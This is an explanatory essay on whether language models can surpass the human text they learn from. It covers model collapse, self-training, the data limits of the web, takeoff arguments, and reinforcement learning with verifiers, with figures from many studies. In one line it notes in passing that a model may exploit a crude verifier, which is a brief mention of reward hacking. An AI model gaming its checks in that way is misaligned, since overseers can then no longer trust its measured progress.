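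Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and varied how strictly the experts kept to the areas they knew. An expert who knew nothing about an area wrote nothing about it at the strictest setting, but at the loosest still wrote down a fifth of the facts that came up, and got them wrong. Stricter settings gave better results, and with enough experts the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. It is hard to say how closely people on the internet keep to what they know, since many write at length about things they don't understand.

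### Answers that nobody in the data knew

Selection only collects answers that somebody already had. Generalization is a harder test of the imitation argument, because the right answer appears nowhere in the data. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a film and another knows which award that writer won. Neither knows which award the film's writer won, but the answer follows from their combined knowledge.

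Abreu and colleagues trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also included as many as 80,000 examples of two-step facts, but only ones where a single expert knew both steps. Then they tested the model on two-step questions where each step belonged to a different expert. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right kind. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37%. The model answered questions about single facts almost perfectly, so most of its errors on the two-step questions came from failing to combine facts it could recall separately.

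The model scored much higher, over 60%, when it could write down the middle step (here, the name of the film's writer) before answering. This technique is called chain of thought. Abreu and colleagues point out that it turns generalization back into selection, because some expert in the data knew each step.

They suggest that a model combines facts when this is simpler than memorizing every example. It could store each two-step example separately, or store the single facts and learn one rule for chaining them. The second option is simpler once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the complexity of the rule. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and 54,500 single facts, so unless the rule is very complex, the model should have learned to combine facts. The score of 34% suggests that real training favors the simpler option only loosely.

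A model can also get further than the expert it imitates by applying the expert's method to larger problems. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that a model that learns a general rule from an expert's examples can use it on problems far too large for the expert to handle in practice.

### Crowds of models

Researchers have also pooled the answers of several trained language models, and here too the benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) combined models' forecasts of real events. On 94 questions resolved after the models' training data ended, the two best methods of combining forecasts were more accurate than any single model. These methods exploited differences in the models' patterns of error rather than giving more weight to the best models. A prediction market, where people bet on what will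 happen, was still more accurate than any single model, even when its odds were taken from the date that model's training data ended.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) describes experiments in which small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed questions with each other before answering. Discussion improved their collective judgement more than pooling their answers did, provided the models came from different families. This gives some support to Salvaggio's worry about AI agents that are all copies of one model, since copies are likely to share blind spots.

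Neither study tests whether a model can outperform the people who wrote its training text, but they suggest that the chess result's requirement that errors differ also matters for current language models.

### Better than whom?

None of these methods removes an error that everyone in the data shares. Until the 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, although a bacterium causes many of them. A model that learned only from those doctors would have given the same explanation, and lowering the temperature would have made it give that explanation more consistently. Voting is especially bad for new discoveries, because at first only one person or a small group believes them.

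Zhang and colleagues write that their result is no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise. Abreu and colleagues say that their three categories leave out "skill discovery", which presumably means learning to do something that doesn't follow from what the experts already know.

The experiments most clearly support the lowest of the three meanings of "exceed human ability", being better than the average person. Even the chess networks, which beat everyone in their own data, only reached about the level of the average player. Selection could take a model much further, close to the best specialist's level in every subject at once.

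A model could outperform the best specialists in their own subjects only if their mistakes were scattered enough for it to average them out. Zhang and colleagues' theorems allow this, because they don't limit how good the experts can be, but none of these experiments tested it with the best people in any field. AlphaZero did become better at chess than any human, but it trained without human games.

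The experiments don't show that a model can surpass humanity as a whole through imitation. Every right answer in Abreu and colleagues' tests was either known to one of the experts or implied by what several of them knew. Still, working out what follows from scattered knowledge could be very valuable, because nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of what people have written.

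## Can a model get smarter by training on its own writing?

According to step 3 of the imitation argument, a model's successor can't learn anything from the model's own writing. This is true if the successor simply copies. But the successor can learn something if the model does some work before it writes, or picks out its better answers. Without an outside check, though, both methods tend to stop producing improvements quickly.

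### What processing cannot add

A theorem from information theory seems to prove step 3. The data-processing inequality concerns a chain M → X → Y, where M is some fact about the world, X is data that depends on that fact, and Y is anything produced from the data alone. It states that

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is everything people have written and Y is what a model writes after training on it, then Y can't contain more information about the world than X does.

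Suppose historians want to know whether two kings signed a treaty in spring or autumn, and the surviving documents fit both seasons equally well. A model could write a million essays about the documents and train a successor on those essays, but without new evidence the successor would still have only an even chance of being right.

Now suppose the documents do settle the question, but only if a reader combines a ship's log, a tide table and a letter that mentions the moon, which nobody has ever done. Under the inequality, the answer is already present in X, however much work it takes to extract. The inequality only rules out learning facts that the data leave open, so it allows a model to work out the season, write it down and pass it on to a successor that could not have worked it out.

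### How copies of copies lose variety

In theory, exact copying does no harm, but real models learn from finite samples. If the model from the Australian example could write infinitely many sentences, its successor would learn the same probabilities, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and so would every model after it.

Suppose each model writes only ten sentences, and its successor learns the frequencies by counting. There is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten sentences mentions Melbourne. If so, the successor gives Melbourne a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it. Eventually another city disappears the same way, leaving only one. Each city's chance of being the last one left equals its original share, so in 30% of cases the models end up always giving a wrong answer.

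One way to measure variety is the chance that two random sentences name different cities, which starts at 0.46. On average, each generation multiplies this chance by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of sentences. With ten sentences, it falls to about 0.16 after ten generations. With a million, halving it would take nearly 700,000 generations. But large samples preserve common statements much better than rare ones. A statement that the model writes once in a million sentences has a 37% chance of being absent from the next million.

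Researchers call this loss of quality and variety "model collapse". Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the term widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later generation on text written by the one before. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church-building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original text in every generation's training data, the damage was minor.

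### Keeping the old text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues pointed out that developers usually keep their human text when they add synthetic text. To see why this matters, suppose each model only has to estimate an average, such as the typical length of a sentence, and learning from one batch of text adds a random error with variance v. If every generation learns only from its predecessor's batch, the errors accumulate, and the variance after n generations is nv.

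If each generation instead adds its batch to everything that came before and trains on the whole pile, the newest batch is only 1/n of the pile and adds only v/n². The total is

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations this is 1.55v, compared with 10v for replacement, and it never exceeds (π²/6)v, or about 1.64v. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for a simple statistical model. In their experiments, small language models also got worse when synthetic text replaced the original text, but not when it was added to the original.

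Some later work is less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues cite, in their paper on introspection, a finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that adding more data stops helping. The two results are compatible. If one sentence in a thousand comes from a flawed model, collecting more of the same mixture will never average out the flaw, but the flaw doesn't have to grow from one generation to the next.

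Model collapse is therefore a result of careless training and can be avoided, but avoiding it doesn't make a model better. Even when the training data accumulates, the error settles at 1.64v, compared with v for the model trained only on human writing.

### A proof against the singularity

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, used model collapse to argue that LLMs won't set off an intelligence explosion. The first version, from January, describes each round of training with a mixture:

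P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

P is the true distribution of real-world data, and Qₜ is the distribution of the current model's output. The next model learns to match a mixture of the two, where αₜ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. Zenil argues that if αₜ shrinks towards zero, the model loses variety through finite sampling and drifts away from the truth. The outside data pull the model's average back towards the true one after each random error. Without them, the errors accumulate as a random walk.

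He also applies the data-processing inequality to training itself. A model of limited size can't store everything in its training text, so it usually holds less information about the world than the text does. It is in effect a lossy compressor, like a program that shrinks a photograph by discarding detail, and training on its own output can't restore the information it lost.

Zenil's remedy is "symbolic model synthesis", the search for explicit mechanisms, such as equations or short programs, that could have generated the data. From the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, a system might construct the program "list the even numbers". The program predicts that 10 and 12 come next, which can be checked against new data. It may still be wrong, because infinitely many other programs produce the same first four numbers.

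The formal result assumes that αₜ approaches zero, which Zenil justified by saying that in stories about the singularity, systems need less and less human input. But his definition of outside signal also includes simulators, feedback from the environment, and answers approved by an external verifier. A system that runs its own experiments could therefore need no human input and still have a large αₜ. The later version of the paper concedes this and says that equating autonomy with collapse is misleading.

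The condition is also incomplete, because a vanishing share of human text isn't enough to cause the drift. In the accumulating pile, the human share after n generations is 1/n, which also approaches zero, yet the error stays below 1.64v. The proof also needs the rest of the text to come from the latest model alone. Developers who keep their old data don't meet this assumption, and those who filter synthetic text before training on it aren't simply matching their model's output. In the later version of the paper, Zenil accepts that such filtering changes the process and says that research on synthetic data doesn't reduce to one universal formula.

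Some of the argument survives these objections. Zenil pointed out in the January version that a verifier is often proposed as the solution, but no perfect verifier exists for open-ended subjects. A second model acting as judge can drift too, and the first model may exploit a crude test. His later, narrower claim is that the ability to generate training data is not in itself a way of improving. Readers of the headlines may have missed how narrow it is. An essay from Web Directions, which runs training for designers and engineers, criticises a blog post that presented the preprint as proof that self-improvement in LLMs is mathematically impossible, and remarks that the headline spreads without the assumptions behind it.

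Zenil also tested the narrower claim with 48 hidden rules that each produced a sequence of zeros and ones. Three programs started with the same eight digits of each sequence and had 14 rounds to find the rule. In each round, the closed program picked a rule that fitted the digits so far, used it to generate another digit, and added that digit to its evidence. The other two received a true digit in each round, one at a random position and the other at the position where its candidate rules disagreed most.

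| Program | Accuracy on the next 64 digits | Rules found exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| True digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| True digit at the most disputed position | 100% | 100% |

The closed program did little better than a coin toss, although its rule always fit its evidence perfectly, so self-consistency is a poor sign of progress. But the other two programs had a built-in advantage because they received up to 14 more true digits, and none of the three was a language model.

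### Working things out before writing them down

In another of Zenil's experiments, however, more computation produced better predictions from the same data. He gave several methods only the first 16 digits of each sequence, but let some of them search through longer and longer programs for ones that fitted those digits. With the largest search, the best method predicted the next 64 digits with 74.8% accuracy, while a small neural network trained only to predict the next digit reached 54.4%. The search had an advantage, because the correct rule was among the programs it considered.

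Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that standard information theory can't describe such gains because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Such a reader sees every consequence of the data at once, so nothing is left to work out. They instead ask what a reader with limited time can learn.

They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the program P that minimises

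|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to describe the data X with the program's help. For the best program, the first term is called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, and the second is called time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that a limited reader can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that reader.

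A file of random passwords has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is no pattern to learn. A long run of 0101 has little of either. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program that stretches a few random digits, the seed, into a long sequence. A reader with unlimited time could work back to the seed and find that the sequence contains very little information. A reader with limited time can't tell the sequence from pure noise, so by this measure a simple computation has created a great deal of randomness.

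Computation can also create structure. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Over many steps, recognisable objects appear and travel across the grid in predictable ways, though the rules don't mention them. A reader with enough time can apply the rules step by step, but one with less time does better by learning what the objects are and how they move. The program that reader learns is longer and richer than the one that produced the data.

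The same reasoning gives a counterexample to step 3. Suppose a model can multiply but can't factor. It writes its own version of Yudkowsky's list by choosing primes and multiplying them, then putting the product before the primes in each row. After millions of rows, it has a training set for factoring, with answers it could never have found from the products alone. A successor trained on these rows might be able to factor small numbers. Nobody supplied new information or checked the answers, which are right as long as the multiplication is right. This method works for any problem that is easy to do forwards and hard to do backwards.

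It isn't clear how far this goes. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity measures how much structure a model takes in, not whether that structure is useful for any particular task. They prove that data with ever higher epiplexity exist, given a standard assumption from cryptography, but the proof guarantees only very slow growth. Their best example of superhuman ability is AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. It had a perfect verifier, because the rules of the game determine who has won.

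### When a model marks its own work

Most tasks don't come with answers guaranteed to be correct by how the task was built, so a model without a verifier has to judge its own attempts. The simplest way is to favor the answers it assigns the highest probability. Suppose the model from the Australian example generates text at a temperature of 0.5, and its successor trains on that text and then generates its own at the same temperature. The probability of "Canberra" rises from 70% to 91% and then to 99.3%. The later models are better at geography, even though they received no outside information about the capital.

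Audrey Huang and colleagues call this sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024). In their account, the model already assigns some probability to good answers, and self-training moves more probability onto the answers it rates highly. The successor can then produce in one attempt what its predecessor could find only by writing many answers and choosing among them. The less likely the good answer was at the start, the more attempts the model needs to find it. An answer it writes once in a hundred attempts takes about a hundred attempts to find, and one it writes once in a billion is out of reach in practice. When the most probable answer is wrong, sharpening makes the model more confident in its mistake, just as a low temperature did with the tempting blunder in chess.

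A model can improve on its first answer if it can check answers more easily than it can produce them. Yuda Song and colleagues studied this difference, the generation-verification gap, in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Factoring has a large gap, because multiplying two numbers is enough to check a proposed answer. A question about who won an obscure election has almost none, because a model that can't produce the right name can't pick it out either. Song and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow with the computation used in pretraining, but that repeated rounds of self-improvement soon stopped helping.

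Simple arithmetic shows why the gains run out. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving any problem of a certain kind on each attempt, and always recognises a correct answer. With five attempts at each problem, it will solve about 92% of them, and a successor trained on the accepted answers might do that well on its first attempt. The next round can then add at most eight percentage points. Problems the model never solves yield no correct answers to train on, so it will improve on them only if practice on easier ones happens to help.

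Real models are also worse judges than this. Zhang and colleagues report that when LLMs repeatedly criticise and revise their own text, it stops improving much after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models often fail to correct their reasoning and can make their answers worse. In some experiments they failed to fix an error even when told where it was. Asking a related model to judge may not help much. When Zenil tested 26 language models on predicting sequences of digits, models from the same family tended to make more similar errors than models from different families, though he calls this finding exploratory.

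### How much human text is left

Training on synthetic text matters partly because people can't supply as much new text as developers want. *Will we run out of data?* (2024), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for poor quality and the limited value of training on the same text repeatedly. The estimate ranges from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and excludes private text such as emails. The paper projects that developers will be using all of this stock at some point between 2026 and 2032.

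Alibaba said it trained Qwen3, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, including some text that earlier Qwen models had written. That total is roughly an eighth of the central estimate for the stock of human text, so about three more doublings of the training data would exhaust the stock. People keep writing, but AI now writes a growing share of what appears on the web.

### Simulated people and simulated geniuses

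The AI safety writer Roger Dearnaley worried more about who had written the human text than about how much of it there was. His *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023) ("FOOM" is slang for a very fast takeoff) builds on the distinction between a simulator and its characters. A large enough model could portray an average person better than any novelist or actor, but the person would still be average.

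Dearnaley allows one important exception. Groups of people write encyclopedia articles and scientific papers slowly, with many rounds of debate and editing. A very capable model could learn to write text of that quality in one pass. He thinks this would be valuable and might help with the early stages of a takeoff, but he expects the gains to stop eventually.

A developer might then ask the model to simulate someone cleverer than anybody in the data. Dearnaley says a little text exists from people with IQs of up to about 160, and guesses that a model could extrapolate to an IQ of 180, maybe 200 and perhaps 220. He settles on 240 to be generous.

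Dearnaley expects a limit because some effects of intelligence are much easier to imagine than others. It is easy to picture a cleverer person solving familiar problems faster and with fewer mistakes, and not much harder to picture one with a larger vocabulary and more skills, who reliably solves problems that others solve only occasionally. But a much cleverer person would also solve problems that nobody in the data has ever solved, and would combine these new abilities in ways that are even harder to foresee. The hardest person to imagine is one who grew up among equals, with teachers, colleagues and a scientific tradition at the same level. Dearnaley compares the problem to films about geniuses, whose writers tend to make the same predictable mistakes.

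This is a good argument that prompting alone won't produce superintelligence, though it applies less well to text such as experimental results, which don't depend on how clever the author is.

### The price of a new internet

Dearnaley sees only one reasonable way for LLMs to get past an IQ of 240. The simulated agents would have to write a new internet, at least as large as the existing one, and developers would have to pretrain a new model on it. The new model's agents would then have to write another internet.

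He estimates the compute needed by supposing that the new agents are k times as able as the old ones. He assumes that the model simulating them needs at least k times as many parameters, so each token takes k times as much compute to write. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model's training text should grow in proportion to its size, so the agents also have to write k times as much. The total compute therefore rises by a factor of k². Going from an IQ of 100 to 240 makes k = 2.4, so writing the new internet would take 5.76 times as much compute as simulating the writing of the old one. Another 2.4-fold increase would bring the figure to about 33, and an IQ of 1,000 would bring it to 100. The old internet took almost no compute to produce, because people had already written it.

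The calculation treats IQ as an amount, like weight, but an IQ score shows how far someone is from the population average, with 15 points for each standard deviation. A score of 240 would be more than nine standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve that far out, about one person in 200 billion billion would score that high, so no test could ever be calibrated for it. There is also no reason to think that a person with an IQ of 150 uses one and a half times as much computation as an average person. Dearnaley recognizes this problem and redefines high IQs as multiples of the computation needed to simulate an average person. A higher IQ then requires more computation per token by definition, but nobody knows how much more intelligent an agent becomes with 2.4 times the computation.

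The claim that the text must also grow by a factor of k is open to doubt too. Hoffmann and colleagues measured how to reduce prediction loss on human text with the least compute, not how much text a system needs to reach a given level of ability. People become experts after reading far less than an LLM does. Dearnaley answers that evolution gave the human brain a lot of built-in structure, that people also learn through their other senses, and that an LLM's training procedure doesn't become more efficient just because the characters it simulates are cleverer. This is a reasonable reply if the training procedure is fixed, but clever agents might invent a better one.

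Even if the law is right, it may be less of an obstacle than it seems. By the usual approximations, which Finzi and colleagues also use, training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, while generating D tokens takes about 2ND. Writing the new internet would then take only a third as much compute as training on it, and training compute rises by a factor of k² anyway when the model and its text both grow by a factor of k. But if the agents think before they write, and discard nine tokens of drafts for every one they keep, writing takes about 20ND operations, more than three times as many as training. Dearnaley adds that simulated scientists can't report the results of experiments that nobody has performed, so some of the new internet would also need real laboratories.

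The quality of the new text is probably a more serious problem than its price. If the simulated genius only resembles a genius in a film, the next model will learn from billions of pages of convincing nonsense, and nothing in the training loop will reveal the mistake.

After publishing the essay, Dearnaley added what he called a significant proviso for subjects where a system can get quick, reliable feedback at a reasonable cost, such as mathematics, physical actions in simulated environments, and perhaps coding. A proof checker can reject a bad proof whatever the supposed IQ of its author, so a model could generate its own high-quality training data in these subjects and might rapidly become far better than people. He doubted that this would extend to all the science and engineering a takeoff would need. Superhuman AI mathematicians might arrive long before equally able AI scientists, because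 it takes much longer to find out whether scientific research is correct and valuable.

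## Does reinforcement learning take a model beyond its human data?

A verifier gives a model something to learn from besides human text, whereas the case for step 3 assumes that whatever a model writes comes only from its training text. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the result depends on how the program behaves, which may be something nobody has written down. A successor trained on the programs that worked learns from those results as well as from human text. Strictly speaking, a proof checker adds only computation, since its verdicts follow from the axioms, but a model with limited time can learn from that too.

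Each right-or-wrong verdict on a model's answer carries little information. If the model gets a problem right half the time, a verdict gives one bit, as much as a coin toss. If it is right 2% of the time, the average verdict gives about 0.14 bits, because the verdict is nearly always "wrong". If it is never right, the verdicts give no information. So reinforcement learning works best on problems that a model can already solve now and then, and most of the dispute over its limits concerns this dependence on what the model can already do.

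### Go without human games

The clearest example of a system that surpassed people through trial and error is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go and didn't involve language. In 2017, it learned the game without seeing any human games. It started with a neural network with random settings. Given a board position, the network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used the network to explore 1,600 simulated continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network alone would have produced. Training then brought the network's probabilities closer to the results of the search and its estimate closer to the actual winner, which in turn improved the next search.

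After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

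A later program, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It had trained for nine hours on thousands of Google's AI chips.

Go and chess suit this method unusually well. The rules are exact, so the program can simulate any continuation perfectly. Every game has a clear result, and playing more games takes only computation. Self-play also gives the program an opponent of equal strength, so it wins about half the time and learns more from the results than a beginner who plays only champions and loses every game.

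Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to language than to games. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in a game. A Go player never has more than 361 places to put a stone, while an LLM chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at every step of an answer that may run to thousands of steps. A network that started from random settings would almost never produce a correct proof, so developers start from a pretrained model, which produces correct answers often enough to reward. Yue and colleagues call pretraining a double-edged sword because it also keeps most of the model's attempts close to what it learned from people.

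### One round of training

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book about reinforcement learning for LLMs, RLVR lets a model try its own approaches to a problem and reinforces the ones that lead to the correct answer.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, as the standard algorithm for this. One round goes as follows.

1. The model receives a problem and writes a group of answers, often eight.
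2. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program works out each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The program adjusts the network to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

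Suppose two of the eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. The advantage applies to every token in the answer, so if the model made a mistake halfway through and got the right result anyway, the update reinforces the mistake too.

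If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a dead zone, because it affects the problems the model most needs to learn from.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model that rarely succeeds at first. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model learned to write code in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove that a program meets its specification. The model's average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 after 430 updates. The whole run called the verifier about 200,000 times.

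### New ability or better odds?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with probability 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.99. If RLVR raises the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 2% to 50%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) hardly changes. The trained model is far more useful, but it can't do anything that the base model couldn't do given many attempts and a verifier to identify the correct ones.

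If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a group of eight answers contains a correct one about 15% of the time, so the model learns something from roughly one round in seven. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, it learns from one round in 12,500. If its chance of success is zero, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has no success to reward, however long it runs.

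In practice, nobody can show that the base model's success rate, p, is exactly zero. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that 128 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 2.3%. Even random typing would eventually produce any proof, so asking whether a base model "already" has an ability only makes sense relative to a realistic number of attempts.

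### Curves that cross

Yue and colleagues gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RLVR. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on mathematics, and other Qwen models on programming and on problems with diagrams. With one attempt, the models with RLVR did better. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the models without RLVR caught up and then did better. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter model scored about nine percentage points higher without RLVR than with it when given 128 attempts at each problem.

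In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO, then tested it on those problems and on new ones.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
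| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The paper also compares which problems the models solved before and after training. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On 51 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had missed.

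Some correct answers in mathematics could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. Among the hardest school-level problems each model could solve, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 out of 25, and the trained model to 23 out of 25. They concluded that the base model's abilities limit what current RLVR can achieve. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, raised the entire curve.

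A defender of the imitation argument can take these results to mean that RLVR only teaches a model to give its best human-like answer every time. That would still be a big improvement. The base model solved almost seven times as many of the new problems in the table with 256 attempts as with one.

### Training for longer, and on harder problems

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that most experiments had stopped too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps, on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some tasks, the trained model often succeeded where the starting model had failed every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weak. On some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, the trained model solved the same number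 of problems or fewer when both models were given many attempts. The starting model had learned from the reasoning of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, so this wasn't a test of what RLVR can do with human text alone.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can create new ability while pass@256 falls. If a model's true success rate on a problem is one in eight, its pass@256 is already within about one part in a quadrillion of 1. More training on that problem can't meaningfully raise this figure, but it makes the model's answers less varied, and the model may lose rare solutions to other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training set, the paper's model improved its average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

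Chen and colleagues also followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on the harder benchmarks. Their training scored a wrong answer as −1, so eight failures still lowered the probability of those answers and raised the probability of others.

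This counters the claim that falling curves prove the model learned nothing new. Chen and colleagues turned their finding into a training method that puts most of the weight on unsolved problems, but the gains were small. On the 2025 AIME, the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the change was 0.4 percentage points or less. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends that developers treat three jobs separately: keeping rare solutions, making good solutions reliable, and discovering new ones. It suggests that ordinary RLVR mostly makes good solutions reliable.

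Training on a few worked solutions from another model helps more. Cai and colleagues picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher model's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO. After three rounds of this, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The models needed a teacher to supply the first correct solutions. This doesn't solve the problem for a takeoff, because the most capable model has no better model to learn from.

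The largest gain from reinforcement learning itself comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), in which a model learned to write formal specifications of what programs should do. After 256 attempts, the model trained with RLVR had solved 289 of 300 problems, compared with 257 for its starting model. It solved 33 that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model could probably have solved some of the 33 with more attempts.

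### Why reliable steps matter

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation of how better odds on individual steps can turn into new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all five right 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time, and would probably fail in all of 128 attempts. If RLVR raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the chance of solving the problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

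To test this, they invented tasks that no model could have memorized. One was a toy version of the Enigma cipher machine. A model has to combine settings such as ACZ and BBC by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, which gives BDB. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems a model had failed 128 times before training, 22.6% became reliably solvable, with an average success rate of about 60%. Some Llama and Gemma models got worse at operations they had already mastered.

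Yue and colleagues could reply that the model already had the ability before training, since a model with a 0.24% success rate would solve the problem at least once in 1,000 attempts about 91% of the time. That reply fails for longer tasks. If a task has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would complete the task about once in 29 billion attempts. At 95% per step, it would succeed more than a third of the time. Nobody can run 29 billion attempts, so on long tasks it makes no practical difference whether training created the ability or only made the steps reliable. A long enough series of ordinary steps could also lead to a result that no person has reached.

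This doesn't help if a step needs an idea the model never has. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RLVR made models much better at separate mathematical skills, often raising accuracy above 69%, but accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a different kind of strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to solve chains of three to five problems after it had seen examples of two linked problems. Without those examples, it made no progress on the chains, even though it could do each part. Wang and colleagues' models succeeded without such examples in their training, perhaps because their pretraining had included plenty of multi-step working.

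Studies of models' internal activity haven't settled the question. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, inserted arithmetic mistakes into a small model's working and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, which suggests that the model didn't get better at representing mistakes. Its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems in a sample of 128. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), by contrast, identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning whose scores rose from close to zero early in training to clearly positive by the end.

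These experiments suggest that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable, which sometimes lets it solve problems it couldn't solve in practice before. They provide little evidence that RLVR regularly produces new strategies. But nearly all of them used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so they are weak evidence about what the largest companies' models can learn.

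### Problems the model sets itself

RLVR needs problems as well as a way to check answers, and people wrote most of the problems in these experiments. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a single model write programming problems and then solve them. In some problems, the model saw a program and had to predict its output for a given input or find an input that would produce a given output. In others, it saw inputs and outputs and had to write the program. A computer ran the code to check each answer.

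The second kind of task is like the list of products and primes from the earlier sections, because running a program is often much easier than working back from its output.

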